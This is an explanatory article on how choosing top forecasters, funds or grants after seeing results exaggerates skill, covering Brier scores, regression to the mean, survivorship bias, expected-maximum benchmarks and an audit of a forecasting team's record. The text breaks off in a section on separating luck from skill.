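# Judging track records built from past top performers: forecasters, funders and research programmes

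## Why choosing the best performers afterwards exaggerates skill

A track record is a set of scored past results offered as evidence of skill. The skill may belong to a person, such as a forecaster or fund manager, or to an organisation, such as a grant-making foundation. This use of past results is reasonable up to a point, because skilled people tend to get better results and past results are often the only evidence available.

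A track record is weaker evidence of skill when the presenter chose whose record to present after seeing the results. The pool is everyone who could have been presented as the top performer, including those who did badly or dropped out. Suppose an investor names one fund manager in January and reports that manager's return in December. This is an ex ante selection, because the investor chose before seeing the results. If the investor instead waits until December, sorts the whole pool by return and reports the top manager's return, this is an ex post selection. Both reports may be accurate, but only the ex post report is guaranteed to show the highest return in the pool, whatever the managers' abilities.

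The same distinction applies to backtests, which calculate how a rule or a forecaster would have done on past cases. The finance course notes *Backtesting and Validation* list three ingredients: a rule (each month, buy the cheapest 30% of stocks), a history to run it on, and a measure of performance. A backtest of one rule fixed in advance involves no selection. If a researcher tries 200 rules and reports the best, the result is what the notes call "a selection statistic", which depends on the number of rules tried as well as the merit of the winning one.

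### Scoring a single forecast

Forecasting shows the problem most clearly, because forecasts have exact scores. Take a forecaster who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. Count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, subtract the forecast from the outcome and square the difference. If it rains, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49. Lower is better, a perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Some authors double the figure or reverse its sign, which changes nothing in a comparison between two people.)

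Now suppose that 70% is exactly the right probability. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, writes the expected score of a forecast *q*, when the true probability is *p*, as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p), here 0.21, comes from the weather, and no forecaster can reduce it. The other term is the forecaster's error. A rival who says 80% has an expected score of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, and so is the slightly worse forecaster. But when it rains, the rival scores 0.04 and the better forecaster scores 0.09. It rains on seven such days in ten, so the worse forecaster will probably look better if we judge them on only one forecast.

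Scoring forecasters on more questions makes it easier to tell skill from luck, but only slowly. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers a forecaster whose probabilities for events that are really toss-ups are always 10 percentage points off. This forecaster has about a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. MacKay applied the same reasoning to his own win in a 2010 tournament in his university's mathematics department, which covered the 64 matches of the football World Cup. He led by 0.002 in average score, but by his rule of thumb a winner would need a lead of more than 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster. He concluded that he had probably been lucky.

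### Skill plus luck

A simple model covers all of these cases:

observed result = skill + luck

Each result combines skill and luck, and we observe only their sum. Skill is the average result someone would get over a very long run. Luck is the difference between a particular result and that average. It averages zero across the pool and is independent from one result to the next.

People at the top of a ranking tend to have had good luck. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 10 have a skill of 1 and 90 have a skill of 0, and that luck is equally likely to add 1 to a person's score or subtract 1. In a typical round, five skilled people score 2, 45 unskilled people score 1, the other five skilled people score 0, and the other 45 unskilled people score −1. The top five are all skilled, but they also all had good luck, because a score of 2 is impossible without it. Their expected average in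 the next round is 1, half their previous score, although their skill hasn't changed. The other five skilled people are just as good as the top five, but bad luck ranked them below 45 people with no skill.

The fall from 2 to 1 is regression to the mean. Extreme performers tend to score closer to average next time because part of their first result was luck. The fall occurs in the model without complacency or the pressure of success, which people often use to explain it. In work on experiments, a related term is the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments in randomised trials, gives as one definition the gap between the selected treatment's estimate and its true average.

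Selection can also happen when people drop out on their own. If the bottom half of the 100 people give up after one round, the remaining fifty have an average recorded score of 1.1. Five of them are skilled, so their average skill is 0.1, the same as in the original pool. Studying only these fifty would be survivorship bias, the error of studying only those who lasted or succeeded. This bias matters wherever people leave a field quickly. *Blinded by Bias* (Handy and Meksi, 2025) reports substantial dropout among managers of futures funds, even among the biggest and best.

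A larger pool makes this worse because an extreme result from luck becomes more likely. The forecaster described earlier, who is 10 points off on toss-ups, has roughly a 15% chance of beating a perfect rival over 100 questions. With ten such forecasters, erring independently, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is about 80%. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, spreading the contestants' typical errors evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities and so got nearly the same score. The less accurate ones gave more varied probabilities, and a few happened to err towards the actual outcomes.

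Aldous acknowledges that this is an extreme case. When he gave contestants errors ranging from 15 to 45 points, so that even the best were fairly inaccurate, the more accurate ones won more often, though still less reliably than one might expect. His contestants also err independently, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together. Luck matters more, however, when there are fewer questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives the example of a contest with 200 forecasters and only 10 questions, where the top three places might owe as much to luck as to skill.

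### Two ways to build a record out of winners

So far the winner has been a single contestant. People present two different things as the record of "the top performers", and these exaggerate skill by different amounts.

One kind of track record is that of the best single performer. Someone adds up each performer's results over the whole period and presents the performer with the highest total. That performer actually produced all of the results, in that order.

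A best-of-each-period record takes the top performer of each month or year, chosen in hindsight, and joins their results as if one actor had produced them. A chart of how "the leading forecasters" did each year is this kind of record if the leaders are just those who turned out to be right that year.

In an example from *Week 10*, a set of slides from the same finance course, 1,024 analysts with no skill each make one call a month, with the same odds as a coin flip. After ten months, on average, one of them will have been right every time. A record that combines the best call from each period needs only two analysts to be perfect, provided that they always disagree. One of them is then right each month, so the combined record stays perfect however many months it covers.

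*Think Before You Forecast* (2026), a paper on machine forecasts of time series, states that if one chooses the most accurate of several candidate forecasts after seeing each outcome, the average error can never exceed that of the best fixed candidate, because the smallest error on each occasion is no larger than any other candidate's. In the paper's example, the outcome is −1 or 1 with equal chances, and one candidate always forecasts −1 while the other always forecasts 1. Choosing afterwards gives an error of zero, while sticking with either candidate gives an average squared error of 2. The best forecast available beforehand is 0, which has a squared error of 1.

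### A hundred forecasters with no skill

The exaggeration is easy to calculate when the forecasters' true skill is known. In a hypothetical group of 100 forecasters with no skill, each forecaster gets a score in each of 12 periods. The scores are drawn independently from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and higher is better. Any expected average other than zero among the forecasters selected is then due entirely to the selection.

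In a single period, the highest of 100 such scores averages about 2.51, and it would average more in a larger pool. The best-of-each-period record takes the highest score from every period, so it also averages about 2.51.

The best single forecaster is judged on the average of all 12 of their scores, including the bad ones. An average of 12 independent scores varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.29. The highest of 100 such averages is therefore about 2.51/√12, or 0.72.

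Finally, someone who picks the last period's winner and follows that forecaster through the next period would score 0 on average, because the winner's luck does not carry over.

| Record | When the choice takes place | Average score per period |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-each-period record | After each period's results | 2.51 |
| Best single forecaster | After all 12 periods | 0.72 |
| Last period's winner, followed into the next | Before each period's results | 0 |

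The joined record's average is thus about three and a half times the best individual's, from the same scores. The ratio is the square root of the number of periods. Over 48 periods, the best single forecaster's average would shrink to about 0.36, because good and bad luck have more time to cancel. The joined record's average would stay at 2.51, so a long history, normally a reason for confidence, does not correct the exaggeration.

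A steady record doesn't rule out this exaggeration either. The chance that any of the 12 joined scores falls below 1 is less than one in a million, so the record has no bad periods to make a reader suspicious. The winners' names are more revealing, because with no skill in the pool, 12 periods will have about 11 different winners on average.

If all 100 forecasters had the same real skill, worth half a point per period, each figure in the table would rise by half a point, to 3.01, 1.22 and 0.50. Only the follower's result would equal their real skill. If forecasters share information and make similar errors, their scores are not independent. The group then behaves like a smaller pool, which lowers the two hindsight figures.

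Real forecasts show the same pattern. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) compared 35 sets of daily forecasts of Slovakia's consumption in the hour before noon, over 1,095 days. A plain average of the forecasts had a typical error of 31.1 megawatts, where consumption was usually around 700. The best single forecaster, picked in hindsight, had an error of 30.4. Picking the best forecaster afresh each day, also in hindsight, brought the error down to 9.4. The paper calls this the "prescient strategy" and properly treats it as a bound that no method of combining the forecasts could beat. Allowing more changes of forecaster lowered the error, because each change was another chance to pick a winner in hindsight. The error was 23.1 with at most 50 changes and 15.2 with at most 200.

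Luck may not explain the whole gap between 31.1 and 9.4, since some of these forecasters may really have been better on certain kinds of day. Devaine and colleagues tested several rules that reweighted the forecasters each day using only past errors, which gives some idea of how much of the gap anyone could have captured in advance. The best rule, when it also had to tune itself along the way, reached 27.8, closing about 15% of the gap. On French data, with 24 forecasters and half-hourly predictions, the best single forecaster had an error of 0.782 gigawatts, worse than the plain average's 0.724, while the prescient record's error was 0.223.

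### Could anyone have made this selection at the time?

A practical test for any record of past winners is whether anyone could have made the same selection at the time, with the information that then existed. A record can fail this test even if every result in it is real. A client could have hired the best single forecaster of the last 12 periods in the first period, but nothing then distinguished that person from the other 99. No single forecaster produced the best-of-each-period record, so to match it a client would have needed to know, before every period, who was about to win.

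Walk-forward validation is a standard procedure in finance built on this test. *Backtesting and Validation* describes a researcher who chooses a rule using an early period of data, scores it on the period that follows, then moves both periods forward and repeats. Each choice uses only data available at the time. The notes also warn that a researcher who runs the procedure on many rules and reports the best is again selecting after seeing the results.

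Following last period's winner passes the test, but whether it improves results is an empirical question. It does when skill lasts and differs enough between people to be detectable despite luck. In the invented pool it brings no benefit. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, report a real case in which it did harm. They scored a set of statistical forecasters on predicting how many hard drives would fail in a large storage company's fleet. Nine different forecasters led in at least one of the 34 quarters, and choosing the leader from past scores lowered the cumulative score, which a chart of each quarter's best forecaster would not have shown.

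The same problem arises outside forecasting. A funder who lists the grants that turned out well is selecting, after the results, from all the grants the funder made. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* looks back on the wins of a programme that gave individuals budgets to make grants. It discusses a grant to ChinaTalk, an outlet covering China and technology, which two people had been running part-time on $35,000 a year. ChinaTalk has since raised more money and is growing to five full-time employees. The decision to make the grant came before these results, but the grant was chosen for a list of wins after them.

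## Find out how the record was selected

To judge whether anyone could have picked a top performer in advance, a reader needs facts that a chart of results usually leaves out. Most of them can be found by asking six questions: who was in the pool, when the top performers were chosen, who left the pool, which cases count, which measure the compiler used, and who compiled the record. A dated document can usually settle each question, and is better evidence than the presenter's memory.

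### Who was in the pool?

A good answer gives the number of entrants and, ideally, a list of them. For 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander ran a contest in which 508 people put probabilities on 71 yes-or-no questions. His report, Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023), links to the anonymised contest data, so anyone can compare the winner with the other 507. A bad answer describes only the winner, as in "our chief analyst has beaten the market three years running". The document to ask for is the list of entrants from before the first result came in or, for a grant-maker, the list of every grant.

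Investment companies can hide the pool a fund was selected from without altering any figures. In *Self-selection bias*, Pietersz describes how companies do this by incubating funds. A company starts several funds, keeps them closed to the public while they build up a history, and markets the ones that do well. The others stay private until they improve, or close. Suppose a company incubates ten funds whose managers have no skill, so that each fund independently has an even chance of beating the market in any year. There is about a 74% chance that at least one will beat it three years in a row. The company can truthfully advertise that fund's three years, and a customer who has never heard of the other nine will think it was the only fund the company started. Only the company's own list of the funds it started would show that there were ten.

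### When did the choice take place?

The contract, announcement or email in which someone first named the performer shows when the performer was selected. Only results after that date are ex ante evidence, even if earlier results appear on the same chart. "We've followed her for years" is a bad answer because it leaves out how many other people the speaker was following.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, separated selection from testing when it compared AI forecasters with professionals. In 2024 it announced that it would pick a team of the best bots using only questions the professionals had not answered, then compare that team with the professionals on the questions they had both answered. For its early 2026 contest, Metaculus also reported the size of the pool (173 bots) and the number of questions (297, of which the professionals answered 99). Papers claiming that AI models match top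 forecasters have relied on backtests, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In these tests on past questions, the model may already have seen the outcomes.

Hedge funds generally choose whether to report to a commercial database, and when a fund joins, the database may backfill its returns from earlier years. Suppose twenty funds start together, and over three years ten of them earn 12% a year and ten earn 2%. If only the better ten then join and the database backfills their returns, it will show an average of 12% for those years, when the real average was 7%. An investor who had searched the database in the first year would have found none of the twenty. Pietersz classes backfilling as a form of self-selection and reports a significant effect on many hedge fund indices. If the database keeps each fund's joining date, deleting every return from before that date is a simple correction.

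### Who left?

Phrases such as "our current team" or "funds open today" are a warning sign of survivorship bias. Earlier membership lists or leaderboards, including copies in web archives, show who is missing. Fund managers have a reason to close funds that perform badly because, as Pietersz observes, investors tend to choose from the top of the league tables without looking at the manager's other funds.

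A forecaster can also try to leave a question that is going badly. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of a research programme called the Good Judgment Project, prevents this. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023), nobody can delete a forecast or withdraw from a question, and the site carries each forecast forward daily until the forecaster changes it. People who lose interest are therefore still scored on their old forecasts.

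### Which cases count?

Forecasters can improve their average score by choosing which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* proves that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. The blogger at Entropic Thoughts, who answered every question in a Metaculus tournament, noticed that some rivals had scored better by skipping hard ones. If a forecaster reports only her average over the questions she forecast, and not how many she could have forecast, she hasn't shown how her record was selected.

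A record may also contain fewer independent cases than it seems to. Metaculus asked separately whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. A forecaster who judged the global spread correctly would get most of these questions right. Metaculus proposed giving related questions less weight, so that asking whether each of 64 teams will win a basketball championship would count as about six questions. When it reweighted its ranking of bots this way, one bot that had answered more than 100 questions fell from 18th to 36th.

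Questions that resolve early cause a less obvious distortion. Metaculus gives the example of a tournament with 100 questions of the form "Will X happen within ten years?" Each has a 20% chance of Yes, spread evenly over the ten years. A perfect forecaster says 20% on every question, an over-optimistic one says 50%, and neither revises.

After one year, about two questions have resolved Yes. The other 98 are still open, because a No is not certain until the ten years are up. On each Yes, the perfect forecaster scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the optimist scores (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, so the optimist leads through the ninth year. In the tenth year, the last two Yes answers arrive along with all 80 No answers, on which the perfect forecaster scores only 0.04 each. The perfect forecaster's final average is (20 × 0.64 + 80 × 0.04) / 100 = 0.16.

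| Time | Resolved questions | Perfect forecaster (20%) | Over-optimistic forecaster (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After year 1 | 2 Yes | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| After year 9 | 18 Yes | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| After year 10 | 20 Yes, 80 No | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Someone who forecast 100% on every question would have had a perfect score of 0 for nine years, and a score of 0.80 at the end. Metaculus's remedy is to leave a question out of the table until its scheduled closing date, even if the answer is already known. Its public leaderboards did not yet do this in 2024.

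Some scoring rules add to the problem. Good Judgment Open and a similar platform, CSET-Foretell, averaged a forecaster's daily scores over the days a question was open. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* gives the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, on a question that will otherwise resolve No after a year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only two weeks out of 52 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 74% for those two weeks and 0% afterwards.

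A reader can check for all of this by asking for the full list of questions, including the ones the performer skipped, with each question's opening date, scheduled closing date, actual resolution date and answer.

### Which measure did the compiler use?

Someone who already has the results can usually find a measure that favours the performer they prefer. Metaculus therefore argues for committing to a scoring method before collecting any data, and a reader can check for a scoring plan dated before the first result. The choice of method can change rankings a lot. In Metaculus's preliminary 2024 results, one bot ranked 40th on the main table of bots but first on a table that compared each bot with the professionals. This was partly because the bot had given "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award that it then won. The professionals had not answered that question, so it counted only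 on the main table.

A score is hard to interpret without its scale. On the Brier scale where constant guesses of 50% score 0.25, a score of 0.23 is barely better than guessing. Good Judgment Open uses a scale that doubles the figure for a yes-or-no question, so the same guesses score 0.50 and 0.23 is much better. Totals and averages are also easy to confuse. Metaculus's "Baseline Accuracy" score is a total, so it rewards people for answering many questions as well as for accuracy.

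First place in a contest partly reflects willingness to gamble. Ryan Kupyn, who won the 2022 contest, told Astral Codex Ten that he structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. He thought other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and he raised his probabilities for the invasion and the economic upsets it would bring. He expected that he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

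### Who compiled the record?

Performers often compile their own records, and *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* notes that they can choose which results to publicise. Nuño Sempere, who co-wrote the paper, belongs to the forecasting team Samotsvety. The team's own record, *Team achievements*, lists first places on CSET-Foretell, which was later renamed INFER and is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Another forecaster's profile on the platform shows ranks out of 152 people in 2020 and 397 in 2021. *Team achievements* also lists results for 16 individual members, 12 of whom have Good Judgment Open scores, all better than the median of other forecasters on the same questions.

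| Samotsvety's claim | Pool | Questions behind it |
|---|---|---|
| First team on INFER in 2020, with −0.912 against −0.062 for the runner-up | 152 individuals; number of teams not stated | Not stated |
| First team on INFER in 2021, with −3.259 against −0.889 | 397 individuals; number of teams not stated | Not stated |
| Twelve members' Good Judgment Open scores, 18% to 37% below the median (lower is better) | Not stated | 139 for one member; not stated for the other eleven |
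| One member first in Good Judgment's "In the News 2021" | 7,000 | Not stated |
| Fourth on Insight Prediction, a betting site, in September 2022 | Not stated | One large bet, on Russia invading Ukraine |

The missing question counts matter most for the INFER scores. These compare a forecaster with the crowd, so zero means about as accurate as the crowd and a negative score means more accurate. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) says that individual scores are cumulative and that forecasters can skip questions. If the team scores are totals too, the 2021 lead of 2.37 could be 0.047 per question over 50 questions, or 0.012 over 200. The ratio between two teams' scores means little. Samotsvety's 2020 score was almost 15 times the runner-up's only because the runner-up's score was close to zero.

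The 2021 win is better evidence than the 2020 one, because a client who hired the team after its first season would have had the winner again. Some of the lead may still reflect skill with the scoring rule, which rewarded high early forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* quotes a team member's comment on a question about antitrust suits against technology companies. He wrote that a Yes would earn him a lot of points, while a No probably wouldn't come for five years, by which time he wouldn't care about his score. Sempere distances himself from this attitude, and one comment isn't enough to tell how much of the lead, if any, came from it.

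The only question count in the table is Eli Lifland's, which he reported himself. His 2022 *Personal forecasting retrospective* gives a Good Judgment Open score of 0.23 against a median of 0.301, over 139 questions. He calls the gap "a bit inflated" because he sometimes picked questions on which the crowd seemed very wrong, after tips from other forecasters. Spotting such questions takes skill, but a client who sets the questions won't benefit from it. He also reports coming 70th of 146 in one contest on AI progress and 15th in another. Samotsvety's entry for him omits both results and lists only a first and a second place in other tournaments, though it links to his full account.

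Samotsvety's homepage quotes Scott Alexander calling the team "around twice as good as the next-best team", but he has also discounted this record. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), he placed forecasters on a scale where the average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. Professional superforecasters score about 35 (the Good Judgment Project gave the superforecaster title to its top 2% each year, and its successor still awards it). He thought Samotsvety's published statistics implied about 50, but called the page "something of an advertisement" because the team had some freedom over which numbers to report. A reviewer suggested about 40 for messier, real-world conditions, which would cut the team's lead over the professionals from 15 points to five. Alexander describes some of his figures as guesses from napkin maths, done partly with the help of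 AI, and he doesn't explain how the reviewer arrived at 40.

Pages like Samotsvety's are still useful because they publish numbers that others can check. The team gives the median beside each Good Judgment Open score, dates its entries, and discloses that its place on Insight Prediction rests on a single bet. It also notes that one member's score got worse after he became inactive. Good Judgment Open profiles list a score for every question, so a member could supply most of the missing counts in a few minutes. Alexander himself accepts that the reported numbers are objective. The page gives a client more evidence than an adviser's reputation alone would, and the client can ask for the results it leaves out.

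### An audit of an invented record

A consultancy advertises that its lead forecaster has a Brier score of 0.12 over 60 questions, while the crowd scored 0.18 on the same questions. A prospective client asks for the documents.

The staff list from January 2024 has twelve forecasters. In December 2025 the firm ranked them and named the best one its lead, so all 60 results came before the choice. Four of the twelve had left by then, and the firm's brochure compares her only with the remaining eight, but the client counts the pool as twelve.

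The list of questions shows that she answered 60 of the 90 available. Twenty of the 60 had closing dates in 2027 or later but resolved Yes early. On those 20, she averaged 0.06 and the crowd 0.21. On the 40 that reached their closing dates, she averaged 0.15 and the crowd 0.165. Her lead therefore falls from 0.06 to 0.015 when the client leaves out the early resolutions.

The measure raises no concern because it is an ordinary average on the 0-to-1 scale, and the firm specified it in a staff memo before the first question opened. The firm compiled the record itself, but it supplies her username on the forecasting platform, and the client reproduces both advertised figures from a separate download.

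The download also contains 25 questions, all now closed, that she has answered since becoming the lead. She averaged 0.168 on these and the crowd averaged 0.170. These are the only results that played no part in choosing her. They are too few to show that she is no better than the crowd, but the client has no good reason to pay for a lead of 0.06. Since the crowd's forecasts are free, the client offers her a short trial on 50 new questions. All of them close within three months, and she must answer every one.

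## Calculate what luck alone would produce

After learning that the lead forecaster came from a pool of twelve, the client in the last example should work out how good the best of twelve records would look if only luck separated them. Her record is evidence of unusual skill only if it clearly beats that benchmark.

Coin tosses are the simplest benchmark for luck. A fair coin has a 1/32 chance of landing heads five times in a row, so if you toss 100 fair coins five times each, about three will land heads every time, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will. If only one of 100 analysts has called five even-odds questions correctly in a row, the analysts as a group have done no better than coins. But 100 coins would produce ten or more perfect runs only about 0.1% of the time, so if ten analysts had perfect records, some of them would almost certainly have skill. Perhaps three would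 have been lucky, though you couldn't tell which three from the five calls alone.

### The expected maximum

Most scores are not simple counts of right and wrong calls. For these, the benchmark is the expected maximum, the average value of the best result in a pool of a given size when only luck separates its members. If luck follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected maximum of *n* results is

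n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at score *x*, and Φ(x) is the chance that a given competitor scores below *x*. The formula weights each possible score by the chance that a given competitor gets it while the other n − 1 all score lower. It then multiplies by *n*, because any competitor could have the top score.

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives code and a table for the expected gap between the best and worst results. The bell curve is symmetric, so the expected maximum is half that gap. For larger pools, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates the expected maximum as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ and gives another formula for how much the best result varies from one pool to the next.

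| Pool size | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Standard deviation of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.35 |

The lead that luck alone should give the top performer is the expected maximum from the table multiplied by the standard deviation of luck in the record. If luck gives a fund's yearly return a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of 100 funds with no skill should beat the average by about 12.5 points in a single year. Over ten years, the standard deviation of a fund's average yearly return falls to 5/√10, or 1.6 points, and the best fund should beat the average by about 4 points a year.

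The benchmark grows slowly with the size of the pool, so a rough guess at the number of competitors is still useful when a presenter won't give the exact figure. A reader who guesses 500 when there were 1,000 will use 3.04 instead of 3.24. Treating the best of 1,000 forecasters as if there had been only one is a far more serious error, because a single forecaster's expected score from luck is 0.

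### Competitors who think alike

The table assumes that the competitors' luck is independent. If half of the variance in each score instead comes from luck that the whole pool shares, such as an election result that surprised everyone, that half moves all the scores together and only the other half affects who comes first. The expected maximum for 100 competitors then falls to 2.51 × √0.5, or 1.77, which is about what 16 independent competitors would produce. If 90% of the variance is shared, it falls to 0.79, which is less than three independent competitors would produce.

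Copies have a similar effect. If the 100 bots in a contest are ten programs, each entered ten times under different names, the right benchmark is 1.54.

It is easy to make this correction twice. The spread of scores within one contest already excludes the shared part of luck, so 2.51 is the right multiplier for 100 competitors when luck is estimated from that spread. But the spread also includes any real differences in skill, so it tends to set the benchmark too high.

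### Correct for the number of comparisons

The expected maximum describes a typical lucky winner, but it doesn't show how good a record must be before luck becomes an implausible explanation. Researchers usually call a result significant if luck would produce one at least as good less than 5% of the time. For a single forecaster named in advance, that means scoring more than 1.64 standard deviations above average.

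This threshold fails when there are many candidates. If 100 forecasters have no skill and their luck is independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of candidates. Each of the 100 then needs a result that luck would produce only 0.05% of the time, and the chance that any of them passes by luck is at most 5%. In the coin example, a coin would need eleven heads in a row instead of five. On the bell curve, the threshold rises to 2.58 standard deviations for ten candidates, 3.29 for 100 and 3.89 for 1,000.

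The correction holds even if the candidates' luck is correlated, although it is then stricter than necessary. Its main drawback is that it misses real skill. A forecaster whose skill puts her expected score two standard deviations above average has about a 64% chance of passing if a client names her in advance and tests her alone, but only about a 10% chance if she is one of 100 candidates. Failing the corrected test is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has no skill, and a client who can wait will learn more by naming her now and scoring her on new questions.

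### Make everyone equally skilled

Both methods need an estimate of how much luck affects a score. When the full results are available, a bootstrap, which is a simulation that reuses real results, can provide this estimate without assuming a bell curve.

A computer can estimate what luck alone would produce by inventing 100 forecasters. For each question, it gives each invented forecaster the score of a real forecaster picked at random, and the same real forecaster can be picked more than once. It then averages each invented forecaster's scores and records the best average. The invented forecasters all have the same expected score, so the best of them is merely lucky. The computer repeats this 10,000 times. If the real winner beats the best invented forecaster in 9,700 of those runs, luck alone would produce such a good winner about 3% of the time. Researchers have used this approach to test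 whether the best economic forecasters are more than lucky.

The bootstrap automatically adjusts for how hard the questions were. If half of the 100 analysts got each of five questions right, drawing from the hats yields about three perfect records, as in the coin example. If the questions were easy and 80 analysts got each one right, it yields about 33 (100 × 0.8⁵), so a perfect record would not be unusual.

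The method can still go wrong when questions are related. Suppose the five questions are whether five technology companies' shares will rise, and half the analysts are habitual optimists. In a good year all five shares rise, and the 50 optimists get perfect records. If we drew from a separate hat for each question, we would expect only three perfect records, and the optimists would appear to have skill. Putting each analyst's five results on one slip fixes this, because an invented analyst then draws them together. The simulation then produces about 50 perfect records, which matches the actual number.

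### Is the winner likely to be the best forecaster?

The benchmark so far tests whether the winner did better than luck would explain. A client who hires the winner of a tournament usually also hopes that the winner is the best forecaster in it, or close to the best. Aldous investigated whether this is true, using the earlier formula for the expected score.

Let *p* be the true probability of an event and *q* the forecast. The event happens with probability *p*, and the squared error is then (1 − q)². Otherwise it is q². The expected score is therefore

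p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

(p − p²) + (p² − 2pq + q²) = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is irreducible randomness, which is the same for every contestant. The second is forecasting error. Over a tournament of *n* questions, the first terms add up to a fixed total and the second terms add up to nσ², where σ is the contestant's typical error (the square root of the average squared error). The more accurate of two contestants therefore has the better expected score.

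The 100 questions in his simulated tournament have true probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, with ten questions at each level. A contestant with an error of 0.1 forecasts 10 percentage points too high or too low on each question, at random. A perfect forecaster's expected total is 16.75, where lower is better, and this contestant should do about one point worse.

In a contest between just two people, the better forecaster usually wins. These are some of the chances that Aldous found:

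| Better forecaster's error | Other forecaster's error | Chance that the better forecaster wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 73% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 87% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 92% |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 91% |

Yet in the tournament described earlier, with 300 contestants and errors from 0 to 0.3, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate. The 100th contestant has an error of about 0.1 and so only a 13% chance of beating a perfect forecaster. But dozens of contestants have errors close to 0.1, and the perfect forecaster has to beat all of them. If these were independent contests, the perfect forecaster would have about a 6% chance of winning twenty in a row.

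The mathematics is clearest when every true probability is 0.5. A perfect forecaster then says 0.5 every time and scores exactly 25 over 100 questions, whatever the outcomes. A contestant with an error of *e* says either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e. On each question, the squared error is 0.25 + e² − e if the forecast leans towards the outcome and 0.25 + e² + e if it leans away. The contestant's total therefore averages 25 + 100e², with a standard deviation of 10e.

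The last column of this table gives the total for someone whose luck is three standard deviations above average, which is roughly how lucky the luckiest person in a pool of 300 would be expected to be.

| Error | Average total | Standard deviation | Chance of beating the perfect forecaster | Total with great luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | – | 25 |
| 0.05 | 25.25 | 0.5 | 31% | 23.75 |
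| 0.10 | 26 | 1.0 | 16% | 23 |
| 0.15 | 27.25 | 1.5 | 7% | 22.75 |
| 0.20 | 29 | 2.0 | 2% | 23 |
| 0.30 | 34 | 3.0 | 0.1% | 25 |

Small errors do little harm on average, because the penalty depends on the square of the error, but they make the score depend partly on luck. The most accurate contestants are unlikely to win because luck changes their scores too little, while the penalty is too large for the least accurate. With three standard deviations of good luck, the ideal error for winning is 0.15, which is the 150th contestant's error. Aldous similarly expects a winning total of around 23 in this case, and says it would be no surprise if the 100th or 200th best forecaster achieved it.

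How far this applies to real tournaments depends on how accurate the best contestants are. When Aldous raised the smallest error from 0 to 0.05, 0.1 and then 0.15, better contestants soon became more likely to win than worse ones. One reason is that the same increase in error adds more to the expected total when everyone is already inaccurate. Going from an error of 0 to 0.1 adds one point, while going from 0.15 to 0.25 adds four. Another reason is that the best contestants no longer give nearly identical forecasts, so some of them can be lucky too. The very best still did not dominate the winners or the top ten.

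The effect became stronger when Aldous drew the errors from a continuous range instead of using a fixed size. If every contestant overestimates probabilities, however, he expects the most accurate one to have a comparatively good chance of winning, because nobody gains when fewer events happen than expected. He also tried having half of the contestants overestimate and half underestimate, with errors from 0 to 0.3. One of the most accurate contestants was then likely to win when outcomes were balanced, but some of the biased contestants did better when outcomes were unbalanced.

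Aldous's most serious reservation is still that the simulation assumes independent errors. When 300 contestants make unrelated mistakes, they produce a huge variety of slightly wrong forecasts, and a few happen to fit the outcomes. Real forecasters tend to be wrong together, so a real contest may contain far fewer distinct sets of forecasts, and fewer chances for a mediocre set to score well by luck. The simulation shows that the winner need not be the best forecaster, but not how often a lesser forecaster wins in practice. Results on later questions are better evidence of that, and Aldous quotes a report that superforecasters stayed accurate for two years after their selection.

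### How many questions does skill need?

MacKay approaches the problem by separating luck from skill within a single score. If *X* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the squared error is exactly

p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (1 − 2q)(X − p)

The first two terms are the expected score from before. The third, which MacKay calls the exposure, is luck. It averages zero, and is always zero for someone who forecasts 50%.

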